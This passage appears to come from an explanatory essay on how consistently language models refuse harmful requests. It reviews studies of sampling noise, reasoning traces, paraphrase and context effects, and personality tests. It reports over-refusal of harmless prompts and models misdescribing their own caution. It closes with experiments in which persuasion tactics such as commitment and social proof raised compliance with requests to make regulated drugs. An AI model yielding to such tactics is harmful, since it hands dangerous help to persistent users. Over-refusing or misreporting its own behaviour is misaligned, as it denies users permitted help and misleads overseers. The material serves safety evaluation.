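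The same study gives a reason not to put too much weight on the opening words. At temperature 2, Qwen2.5 departed from its usual refusal within four tokens in 43 percent of samples. About half of these departures, or roughly a fifth of all samples, no longer matched any known refusal opening. Yet about 93 percent of the model's replies in the same collection were still refusals, so many replies with an unfamiliar opening must have ended in a refusal.

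A simple classifier could also predict the temperature-0 outcome from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. In more than 99 percent of random pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, it gave the refused prompt the higher refusal score. For most prompts, the model's processing of the request already sets a strong tendency to refuse or answer, which sampling only occasionally overrides.

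### Separating the trace from the answer

Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, which gives early draws much more room to matter. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested how much the trace affects refusal, using 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts and four open models. Three were distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, had learned through reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies.

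For each prompt, each model generated five traces at temperature 0.6, and then five answers from each trace. A judge scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. Answers from the same trace would vary as much as answers from different traces if the trace had no influence, and would all agree if the trace fixed the outcome.

| | Distilled Llama 8B | Distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
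|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compliance score | 0.621 | 0.645 | 0.484 | 0.228 |
| Standard deviation across all answers to a prompt | 0.212 | 0.230 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Standard deviation among answers from one trace | 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.003 |

Once the trace was fixed, the spread fell by roughly half in the two distilled models and fifteenfold in GPT-OSS-20B. Some of this drop is an artefact of sample size, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25. For a prompt with a 4 percent chance of compliance, the smaller sample alone would cut the average standard deviation by about half. The averages for the distilled models are therefore weaker evidence than they look, but the drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

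Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one request about identity theft, the researchers sampled ten answers from each of the distilled Llama model's five traces. All ten answers from a given trace received the same compliance score, and the scores for the five traces were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. GPT-OSS-20B produced a similar split on a question about phrases that might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the chance of full agreement within each of five traces would be about one in a million, even with only five answers per trace.

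### Cutting a trace sentence by sentence

To find where in these traces the outcome was decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts for the distilled Llama model and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B whose answers varied greatly between traces but hardly at all within one. Starting from the prompt alone, they added back one sentence of the trace at a time. At each step, the model wrote the rest of the trace and a new answer ten times. The outcome was still undecided as long as the ten answers disagreed.

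In the distilled Llama model, the disagreement fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. The researchers took opening sentences from its traces and generated 15 completions from each. On the identity-theft request, completions averaged a compliance score of 0 after an opening that described someone making the request, and 0.98 after one that treated the crime as a problem to work out. The same two sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 in the distilled Qwen model, which had learned from the same larger model. Some openings left the outcome undecided, with averages such as 0.32 and 0.48 on another request.

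GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually over the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function, but they add that the two models also differ in size, so the training method may not be the cause. The experiment included no commercial frontier models, and because of how the prompts were selected, it can't show how often a trace determines the outcome in general.

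### What is settled before the trace begins

For most prompts, whether the model refuses may be largely settled before the reasoning trace begins. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a classifier to predict refusal from the internal state of four open reasoning models at the first token of the trace. It ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 84 to 95 percent of the time. The token itself was of little use for this prediction, so the information came from the model's processing of the prompt.

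This is compatible with the sampled trace deciding the outcome on some prompts. The classifier was given only one reply per prompt, so it mainly had to distinguish requests a model usually refuses from those it usually answers. When it had to give a yes-or-no prediction, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was 76 to 88 percent. Its errors may include prompts on which the outcome depends on which trace is sampled.

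Ri and colleagues also cut traces after 20 percent of their length and sampled eight final responses from each cut. On a scale where 1 is an even split between refusal and compliance, the average disagreement was already below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give. They conclude that the outcome is mostly settled early in the reasoning. But some of this agreement must come from prompts that the model always refuses or always complies with, which would show no disagreement wherever the trace was cut.

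The wording of a trace can make the outcome look less certain than it is. Traces sometimes switch between sentences that favour refusal and sentences that favour compliance. At about 74 percent of these switches, the model was already either at least 95 percent likely to refuse or at least 95 percent likely to comply.

The outcome may also be decided late in a response. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal signal of refusal in reasoning models that do poorly on safety tests. The signal stayed high through most of the reasoning trace and dropped sharply at the end, whereas better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

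Other kinds of influence can build up slowly. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a reasoning trace that never mentioned the hint. Then they copied longer and longer portions of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers at each step. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually. No single sentence accounted for the whole effect, which persisted even though the hint was no longer in the prompt.

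A tester can't assume that pressure acts at the same point in every case. On the requests Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, one sentence could determine whether the distilled Llama model refused, while a misleading hint had its effect through many small steps.

### Whether to call the variation noise

A refusal that depends on which reasoning trace the software samples has an identifiable cause. Once the trace is fixed, the model may refuse every time or comply every time. The refusal still looks like noise from outside because nobody can predict it from the prompt, and a new seed may reverse it.

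For GPT-OSS-20B, 25 answers from five traces contain little more information than one answer from each, so testers should count traces rather than answers. A tester who reuses one trace could get a long run of refusals even if other traces for the same prompt lead to compliance. For the same reason, Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is inadequate evidence about a model's reasoning and that researchers should study the distribution of traces.

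The two opening sentences led the distilled Llama model to opposite outcomes, though the request was equally harmful under both. A settled disposition to refuse harmful requests should depend on the harm, but on these prompts the outcome depended on an incidental choice of words. The model has a stable probability of refusing, but what decides the outcome of a given run has little to do with the reasons for refusing.

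### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Statisticians divide the error of repeated guesses into bias, the amount by which the average guess is off, and variance, the scatter around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this to the mistakes of language models. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

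$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i (\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i)}$$

The sums run over the questions in a test. We can apply the formula to resistance by counting giving in as 1 and resisting as 0, with 0 as the correct outcome. A prompt with yield rate $y$ has a squared bias of $y^2$ and a variance of $y(1-y)$, which add up to $y$. If a model gives in 3 times out of 10, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 70 percent.

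The three imaginary models from earlier all yield 10 percent of the time on average, but they score differently on this measure. Model A, which yields 10 percent of the time on every prompt, scores 90 percent. Model B, which always yields on the same ten prompts, scores 0. Model C, with its undecided band, scores 25 percent. The measure therefore shows whether a model's failures are scattered across a set of prompts or recur on the same ones.

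Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question on science and general-knowledge tests, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Longer reasoning often indicates a harder question, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but similarly accurate.

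*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the pattern could come from the questions rather than the models. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one can.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged.

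Sampling three replies and following the majority makes a model more resistant to manipulation only if it already resists more than half the time. Voting this way lowers a yield rate of 10 percent to 2.8 percent but raises a yield rate of 60 percent to about 65 percent.

### Does the measure suit resistance?

The measure needs a correct answer to compare against. Hägele and colleagues therefore restricted their main analysis to tasks that have one, and for open-ended safety questions they measured only how much the answers varied. Refusal is clearly the correct answer to a request for instructions to commit a serious crime. But many of the copyright requests whose outcomes flipped most often in Larsen's experiment have no clear correct answer, so nobody can say which of a model's answers to them are errors.

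Error-incoherence also does not account for how often a model fails. For a single prompt it equals $1-y$, so it approaches 100 percent as failures become rare, while a model that always gives in scores 0. RobertM made the general point in another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, using the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this would still be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goal the model pursued would change from one run to the next.

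That reply is weaker for manipulation, because the person making the request supplies the goal. A model that gives in at random once in a thousand attempts has no consistent aim of its own, but a person with a goal can keep asking until the model gives in.

Another co-author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and distinguished it from consistency within a single transcript. The distinction matters for the identity-theft request, where trace averages of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 give a yield rate of 40 percent and an error-incoherence of 60 percent. All the variance is between traces, because the answers from any one trace agree.

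The hardest problem is accounting for severity, because a model that occasionally gives full instructions can have a lower error than one that never gives useful help. Suppose judges score compliance from 0 for a full refusal to 1 for full instructions. Half of one model's replies are full refusals, and the other half score 0.2 because they discuss the topic without giving useful help. Its squared bias and variance are both 0.01, so its error is 0.02 and its error-incoherence is 50 percent. A second model refuses in 99 replies out of 100 and gives full instructions in the other one. Its error is 0.01, and its error-incoherence is 99 percent.

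The first model never provides anything dangerous, while the second eventually gives everything to a user who keeps trying. Yet these numbers make the second model's errors look smaller and more erratic. A tester can avoid this confusion by reporting a separate yield rate for each level of harm.

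## Rewording the request and changing the setting

Every yield rate applies only to the exact wording tested. A model that refuses a request in every sample may comply in every sample when the request is reworded. Repeating the original wording can't reveal this.

The law of total variance needs one more term to cover this. If $y_{qw}$ is the yield rate of request $q$ in wording $w$, and $\bar y_q$ is its average over wordings, then

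$$\text{Var}[A] = \text{Var}_q\big[\bar y_q\big] + \text{E}_q\big[\text{Var}_w[y_{qw}]\big] + \text{E}_{q,w}\big[y_{qw}(1-y_{qw})\big]$$

The terms on the right are the variance between requests, between wordings of one request, and between samples of one wording. Suppose a request has five wordings, and a model always gives in to one of them and never to the other four. Its average yield rate is 20 percent, and all of its variance, 0.16, is between wordings. If another model gives in 20 percent of the time on each wording, its variance is also 0.16, but all of it is between samples of one wording. A tester who repeats just one wording will see the first model give in either always or never.

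In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of statistics about genes and asked for a ranked list of 20, ten times with each of two wordings. Each model's list hardly changed between runs with the same wording. But the overlap between lists from different wordings (genes on both lists divided by genes on either) was 1.00 for Claude, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini, which means Gemini's lists had only 3 genes in common.

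The change in Gemini's list may have been justified, because one wording stressed statistical significance and the other stressed the size of the effect. Claude's perfect consistency didn't guarantee quality, since in another ranking task it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

### Paraphrases of harmless requests

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied refusals of harmless prompts that look somewhat risky. They sampled 2,000 prompts from three existing collections and generated five variants of each by swapping words, changing the formality, making suspicious keywords milder or harsher, or rephrasing the sentence.

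Each variant had to pass three automatic checks. Its similarity to the original, measured by comparing sentence vectors, had to be at least 0.60. It could share at most 90 percent of its characters with the original, which ruled out trivial edits. Safety classifiers had to score it between 0.30 and 0.70, the middle of their scale. The resulting set, ParaGuard, contains about 10,000 prompts. Nine models answered them at temperature 0, and a search for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't" identified the refusals.

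To measure inconsistency, Anonto and colleagues took each refused prompt and found the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered. They scored each pair by how differently the model processed the two texts:

$$\text{score} = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,P + 0.5\,\Delta$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between the internal representations of matching tokens, $P$ is the difference in the probabilities the model assigned to them, and $\Delta$ is the difference in how unlikely the two texts were overall under the model. The average over the five pairs is the refusal's confusion index, and an index of 0.75 or more counts as severe.

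| | Harmless prompts refused | Mean confusion index | Refusals with severe confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
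| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% |

Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B refused equally often but had very different rates of severe confusion. Anonto and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses is separate from how consistently it refuses. That is plausible, but the differences look larger in the last column than they are. The mean index ranges only from 0.67 to 0.75, and the typical spread within each model is 0.03 to 0.04. Because the threshold is at the top of this range, a small shift in the mean moves a large share of refusals across it.

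The index also omits the most useful number, which is how many groups of paraphrases drew both refusals and answers. Mistral 7B's 499 refusals could fill about 90 groups completely, in which case rewording would never have changed its decision. They could also be spread across 499 of the 2,000 groups, one in each, and then rewording would have changed its decision for a quarter of the requests. The index does not distinguish between these cases, partly because the nearest answered prompts may come from other groups.

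Another claim is that refusals of safe-looking paraphrases contradict nearby answers more often than refusals of risky-looking ones do. For Mistral 7B, the rate of severe confusion was 59 percent for safe-looking paraphrases (about 19 of 32 refusals) and 28 percent for risky-looking ones (about 5 of 18). These samples are small, and the rate was only 27 percent for safe-looking paraphrases that shared few characters with the original. The difference may therefore come more from similar spelling than from apparent risk.

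### Paraphrases of harmful requests

Every ParaGuard prompt was meant to be harmless, so any refusal was a mistake. ParaGuard therefore doesn't test whether ordinary rewording makes a model comply with harmful requests, and the evidence on that question is much less suitable. Attack researchers reword harmful requests, but they search for wordings that succeed, so their success rates may be far from the effect of a typical paraphrase.

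A direct test would use several wordings of each harmful request, chosen in advance, sample each wording many times, and estimate all three variance terms. If rewording overturned many of the unanimous refusals in Larsen's experiment, much of the models' apparent firmness would depend on the exact wording rather than on what was requested.

### Wording compared with the kind of pressure

One study of pressure, *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), varied the wording separately. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about images, such as the time on a clock or the diagnosis of a pathology slide. When a model answered correctly, the researchers asked again with a message that favoured a wrong answer. The message was a flat statement, a tentative belief, a confident conviction, an appeal to authority or an appeal to what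 other people think.

For a subset of questions, they wrote three more paraphrases of each kind of message. On the log-odds scale, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of one kind. If both spreads are standard deviations, the kind of pressure accounts for about 82 percent of their combined variance ($2.1^2/(2.1^2+1)$).

Eighteen percent can still be a lot in practice. If paraphrases typically shift the log-odds by 0.5, a message that works 30 percent of the time on average would work 21 percent of the time in a weaker wording and 41 percent in a stronger one. Flat statements remained the most effective kind of pressure across paraphrases, but the order of some weaker kinds was no longer clear. A tester who writes only one sentence for each kind of pressure can easily mistake a well-chosen phrase for a powerful kind of pressure.

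### The task around the question

Rewording a request is not supposed to change the reasons for an answer, but changing the setting may. The model receives both changes as text, so the difference between them is in what the text means.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the deployment context, meaning the larger task in which a question comes up. Five models chose between pairs of countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which has the higher life expectancy. They did so either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. With 15 countries, both orders of each pair and 20 repeats, each model made 126,000 choices at temperature 1.

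Trhlik and colleagues then compared each model's choices between pairs of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of 300 comparisons, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context (33 of 60 comparisons) and Llama 3.1 8B the least (15 of 60), so stability did not increase with capability.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also tested one alternative wording and a range of temperatures. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, and rewording did so in 3 of 30. Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about the number expected by chance. In another test, the ranks of individual countries shifted significantly in 36 percent of cases between contexts and 9 percent between wordings.

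Compared with their own averages, all five models ranked countries of the Global North higher relative to the Global South when they had no stated task, and lower in video-blog scripts. On matters of taste, Llama 3.3 70B placed Global North countries an average of 2.7 ranks above Global South countries with no stated task, but only 0.7 ranks above them in video-blog scripts. Rewording the request within a context changed the gap by at most about a third of a rank. The bare question that most tests use is therefore a particular setting that itself affects the results.

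In a second experiment, the same models chose between 50 outcomes, from owing someone a dollar to nuclear war. The order was very similar in every context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in a video-blog script and for none in the other contexts.

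Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap would appear even if context had no effect, because five noisy estimates of the same rate would still differ.

An exploratory experiment with nine models shows a similar problem more clearly. Each model wrote 2,500 texts across the five contexts, and classifiers scored them for emotions and personality traits. The models' rankings on these traits changed considerably between contexts. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree, averaged 0.66. But the typical score differed from a reference text's by only 0.3 percentage points. With scores this close, small changes could reorder the models without any of them behaving very differently.

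A model may not need to make the same choices in every context. Someone who asks for a Reddit post may want an opinion typical of Reddit, and the model may be guessing what that person wants. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the shifts reflect such guesses or changes in the model's own preferences. Guessing what the user wants would not excuse a model that helps with a real crime because the request comes up in a script, but none of these choices tested whether a model would refuse a request.

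### Details that should not matter

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added details that shouldn't affect the right answer. Before presenting a moral choice, they told a short story about something pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). They set the choice "later" to make the story look even less relevant.

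In the main experiment, one action followed a moral rule and the other broke it. Shaw and colleagues didn't sample answers but read off the probabilities that the model assigned to them. With $p_f$ for the rule-following action and $p_v$ for the violation, their measure was

$$\frac{p_f}{p_f + p_v}$$

averaged over both orders of the options. A lucky or unlucky draw therefore can't explain the results.

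The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. In scenarios with a clearly right action, unpleasant stories lowered its probability of choosing that action by more than 30 percentage points on average. Neutral and pleasant stories lowered it too. Compared with neutral stories, which are the proper matched control, the largest average drop in any of the four models was somewhat more than 10 points. So most of Llama's drop came from putting a story of any kind before the choice.

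The stories affected GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, less than the other models. They had no significant effect on its judgments of other people's conduct, though they did affect its own choices in the clear-cut scenarios. Pictures affected the two small models that could view them much less than stories did, with average shifts of less than 2 points.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and in Gemma and Llama the effect grew. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3 4B inferred from a story about an untidy roommate that the user might be in a bad mood, and considered how that might affect the user's decision. The model seems to have been predicting what a person would do. The story is relevant to that prediction, though not to what is right.

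### Personality questionnaires

Many studies have tested language models with personality questionnaires, often ones written for people. If models had stable characters, their answers should not depend much on the order or wording of the questions.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) asked 23 open models to rate 71 statements about themselves from 1 to 5. They tested 250 random orders of the statements and, separately, 100 paraphrases of each statement, at temperature 0. Earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, so changing the order also changed what the model had read before a given question.

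Larger models varied less, but even the largest had a typical standard deviation above 0.3 points. Tosato and colleagues regard this as substantial instability. However, a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the other time has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the figure alone could reflect fairly mild variation. Answers to a few statements could also vary much more than the average.

Keeping earlier answers in context made the 19 smaller models less consistent and the four largest more consistent. Rewriting the statements to suit a language model did not make the answers more stable. In another comparison, which was run at temperature 0.6 and included some commercial models, answers varied more when the models reasoned first. This fits the finding that different reasoning traces can lead to different answers.

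High consistency can mislead as well. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated traits from response bias, a tendency to prefer one end of the scale whatever the question. They modelled each answer as

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is the middle of the scale, $\theta$ is the trait, $b$ is the bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For an anxious statement such as "I worry about things", $k$ is 1. For an opposite one such as "I keep my cool", it is −1. Anxiety pushes the two answers apart, while a habit of agreeing pushes both up.

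The correlation between average answers to the two kinds of statement was −0.82 among 20,993 people, as one would expect if anxiety drives the answers, but +0.68 among 56 models. Across five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. The ten proprietary models were generally less biased than the open ones, but most were still more biased than people. Because these shares describe variation between models, even a modest bias would produce a high share if the traits themselves hardly varied from model to model.

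Tests of resistance can have the same problem. Suppose two models both refuse 95 percent of harmful requests, but one refuses 5 percent of similar-looking harmless requests and the other refuses 62 percent, as Llama 2 13B did on ParaGuard. Half the difference between the two refusal rates, which corresponds to Meyer and colleagues' estimate of the trait, is 0.45 for the first model and about 0.17 for the second. Much of the second model's good record comes from a general tendency to refuse, which a test with only harmful requests would not distinguish from good judgement.

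A questionnaire can also produce repeatable answers that fail to predict behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models about behaviour typical of chatbots, such as refusing too much and adding unrequested disclaimers. The models answered each of 300 items 30 times, and their self-descriptions were extremely stable across runs. Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between self-description and rated behaviour was only 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

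For caution, the correlation was −0.14, although human raters and judge models largely agreed about which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Caution with ordinary requests isn't the same as resistance to manipulation, but these results give little reason to trust a model's own account of how easily it gives in.

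### The person-situation debate

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal. A child's honesty in one kind of test did not predict the same child's honesty in another very well. In 1968, Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research and argued that trait scores seldom had a correlation much above 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variance. He concluded that broad traits explain far less of what people do than most of us assume.

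Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, much as a single question makes a poor exam. Epstein recorded people's behaviour and feelings over many days and found that averages over many occasions were far more stable than single observations. A standard formula shows why. If two single observations have correlation $r$, two averages of $k$ observations each have correlation

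$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $k = 14$, the correlation rises to about 0.86.

Mischel and Philip Peake replied in 1982 that this argument conflated two kinds of consistency. In their study of students' conscientiousness, averaging over occasions made behaviour in the same situation look stable over time, but it increased consistency between different situations much less.

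The philosopher John Doris brought the argument into ethics with his 2002 book *Lack of Character*. One of his examples is a 1972 experiment in which Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a coin in a public telephone for some callers to find. Of the 16 people who found a coin, 14 then helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with one of the 25 who didn't find one. Attempts to reproduce this had mixed results, but minor circumstances seemed to matter more than character in many other experiments too. Doris concluded that people mostly have local traits, such as honesty in exams, and seldom have honesty in general.

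Some defenders of character accept much of this evidence. According to Shaw and colleagues, one reply is that virtue is a skill that takes long practice, so experiments in which most people fail show only that virtue is rare. In the 1990s, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda developed another, which treats personality as a pattern of responses to situations. They and their colleagues observed children at a summer camp and found that one child might become aggressive when warned by adults, and another when teased by other children. Two children with the same average aggression could have quite different patterns, and each child's pattern tended to recur over the summer.

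### Which arguments carry over to models

Epstein's point about averaging applies even better to models than to people because a model, unlike a person, can start each run from an identical prompt with no memory of the last test. Mischel and Peake's objection also applies, since repeating one prompt doesn't show how the model behaves in other settings. An average over many settings comes closer to a general disposition, but it may not reassure a developer, because someone trying to manipulate a model can look for the setting where it resists least.

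The coin experiment observed each person only once, so it can't show whether a particular person who helped would have done so without the coin. But a tester can run the same model with and without the irrelevant story, as Shaw and colleagues did, and see how much its probabilities change. Situational effects are therefore easier to establish for a particular model than for a particular person.

Mischel's low correlations are harder to apply because they measure whether the people who score highest in one situation also score highest in another. If every model refused between 99 and 100 percent of harmful requests in every setting, the rankings might barely correlate between settings, even though all the models would be very reliable. The nine near-tied models in the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues come close to this case. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs its yield rates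 in the relevant settings, for which its rank is a poor substitute.

Doris's local traits describe Larsen's results well, since the models were far more consistent about self-harm requests than about copyright. The idea of character as a pattern of responses fits the results across deployment contexts, where all five models leaned the same way when the task changed. But a stable pattern may also be a weakness, as in a model that gives in whenever someone claims to be an expert.

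Shaw and colleagues suggest that the rarity of virtue may affect models too. Stories in the training text may often present a bad experience as an excuse for behaving badly, and a model that learns to continue such stories would learn to connect the two. Their experiments didn't test this explanation.

Situationists' practical advice for people applies less well to models. A person who knows that bars are a temptation can stay out of them, but a deployed model usually has little control over where it works or what it reads. Shaw and colleagues therefore place the responsibility on developers, who can keep models out of unsuitable settings and remove irrelevant material from prompts. This is easier for a system with a narrow task than for an open-ended chatbot, where the user supplies most of the context.

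## Persuading models to grant requests they tend to refuse

A change of task or an irrelevant story can shift a model's choices unintentionally, while persuasion is a deliberate attempt to shift them. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tried seven principles of human persuasion on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances.

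The principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study. Authority prompts cite an expert, and commitment prompts secure a small favour before asking for a larger one. Liking prompts use praise, reciprocity prompts mention a favour already done, and scarcity prompts set a deadline. Social proof prompts describe what other people do, and unity prompts claim a shared identity, such as a family tie. For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a matched control of similar length, tone and context. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

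A judge model labelled each reply as no compliance, partial compliance (naming ingredients but leaving out details such as quantities) or full compliance. Persuasion raised the share of replies with at least partial compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. These are the averages for each principle:

| | Control | Persuasion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
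| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model and a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Each pairing had 3,000 conversations per prompt type, so a difference of about 2.5 percentage points was typically enough to be significant.

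The judge's ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Jordan (2026) points out in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that the judge was GPT-5 mini, one of the models under test. A judge equally lenient towards both prompt types would distort the two averages more than the difference between them.

### What 500 repetitions buy

The standard error of a yield rate $y$ estimated from $n$ independent samples is

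$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{y(1-y)}{n}}$$

At the average control rate of 35.3 percent, 500 samples give a standard error of 2.1 points. The difference between one control prompt and one persuasive prompt has a standard error of 3.1 points, so a 16-point effect is about five times its standard error. With 20 samples per prompt, the standard error of the difference would be about 15 points, almost as large as the effect.

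Recording only whether a model ever gave in would have missed most of the effect of persuasion. In 500 samples, a prompt that the model yields to just 0.6 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure, so many of the controls would have counted as broken defences, just like the persuasive prompts. Persuasion raised the probability of compliance, but more than a third of the control conversations also ended in some compliance, and almost half of the persuasive ones still ended in refusal. Because the models reasoned afresh in each run, these rates also average over different reasoning traces, which can lead a model to grant or refuse the same borderline request.

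### The choice of control

Compliance varied more among the controls than between the controls and the persuasive prompts. Average compliance ranged from 19 to 57 percent across the controls, although all of them were requests for the same six substances.

The control for commitment was the bare question, which drew some compliance 47 percent of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all drew compliance less often, so a user would, on average, have done better by just asking. Those prompts put the question in a setting, such as an imagined encounter, or attached other material to it. The matched controls, which had the same additions without the persuasion, drew compliance only 19 to 25 percent of the time. The additions seem to have made the models more cautious, and persuasion then partly offset this effect.

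This doesn't invalidate the matched controls as a test of whether a social cue affects a model. But a test of whether a tactic helps the person using it should compare the tactic with the plain request.

### The larger effect in an older model

The same group had found a much larger effect a year earlier in a pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). The seven principles raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33 to 72 percent across 28,000 conversations. The pilot used two requests, one for an insult and one for instructions for making a regulated drug.

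Meincke and colleagues say the smaller later effect isn't surprising, because the pilot used a smaller model that didn't reason before answering and because an insult is an easier request. The second reason explains little, since persuasion in the pilot raised compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 points for the drug. But the average increase fell to 28 points when the researchers tried three more insults and two more drugs on the same model.

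Reasoning can't be the whole explanation either. The group also ran the pilot's prompts on GPT-4o, a larger model that doesn't reason before answering. Persuasion raised compliance only from 23 to 33 percent, excluding the cases where compliance stayed at 0 or 100 percent.

Newer models also seem better at noticing persuasion, and references to it sometimes appeared in their reasoning traces. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), two of the researchers say that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make some cues subtler for the newer models. The 16-point increase was therefore measured with prompts adapted to these models. Crude flattery or an obviously fake deadline might raise compliance less, or even lower it.

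### Requests chosen because models wavered

To choose the six substances, the researchers started from official US lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, grouped the entries by type, and tested how models responded to every candidate without persuasion. They then took one substance from each of six groups for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

This is a sensible way to detect an effect, because persuasion can't raise the rate if a model already complies every time, and even a real weakening of its resistance may not show if it refuses every time. A similar limit affected some of the chosen requests. Jordan reports that commitment raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance by only 15.9 points, the fifth-largest effect of the seven on that model. Jordan's figures for the other two models and the overall average imply that Haiku already complied at least partially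 about 82 percent of the time in the control, so commitment could have raised its compliance by at most about 18 points.

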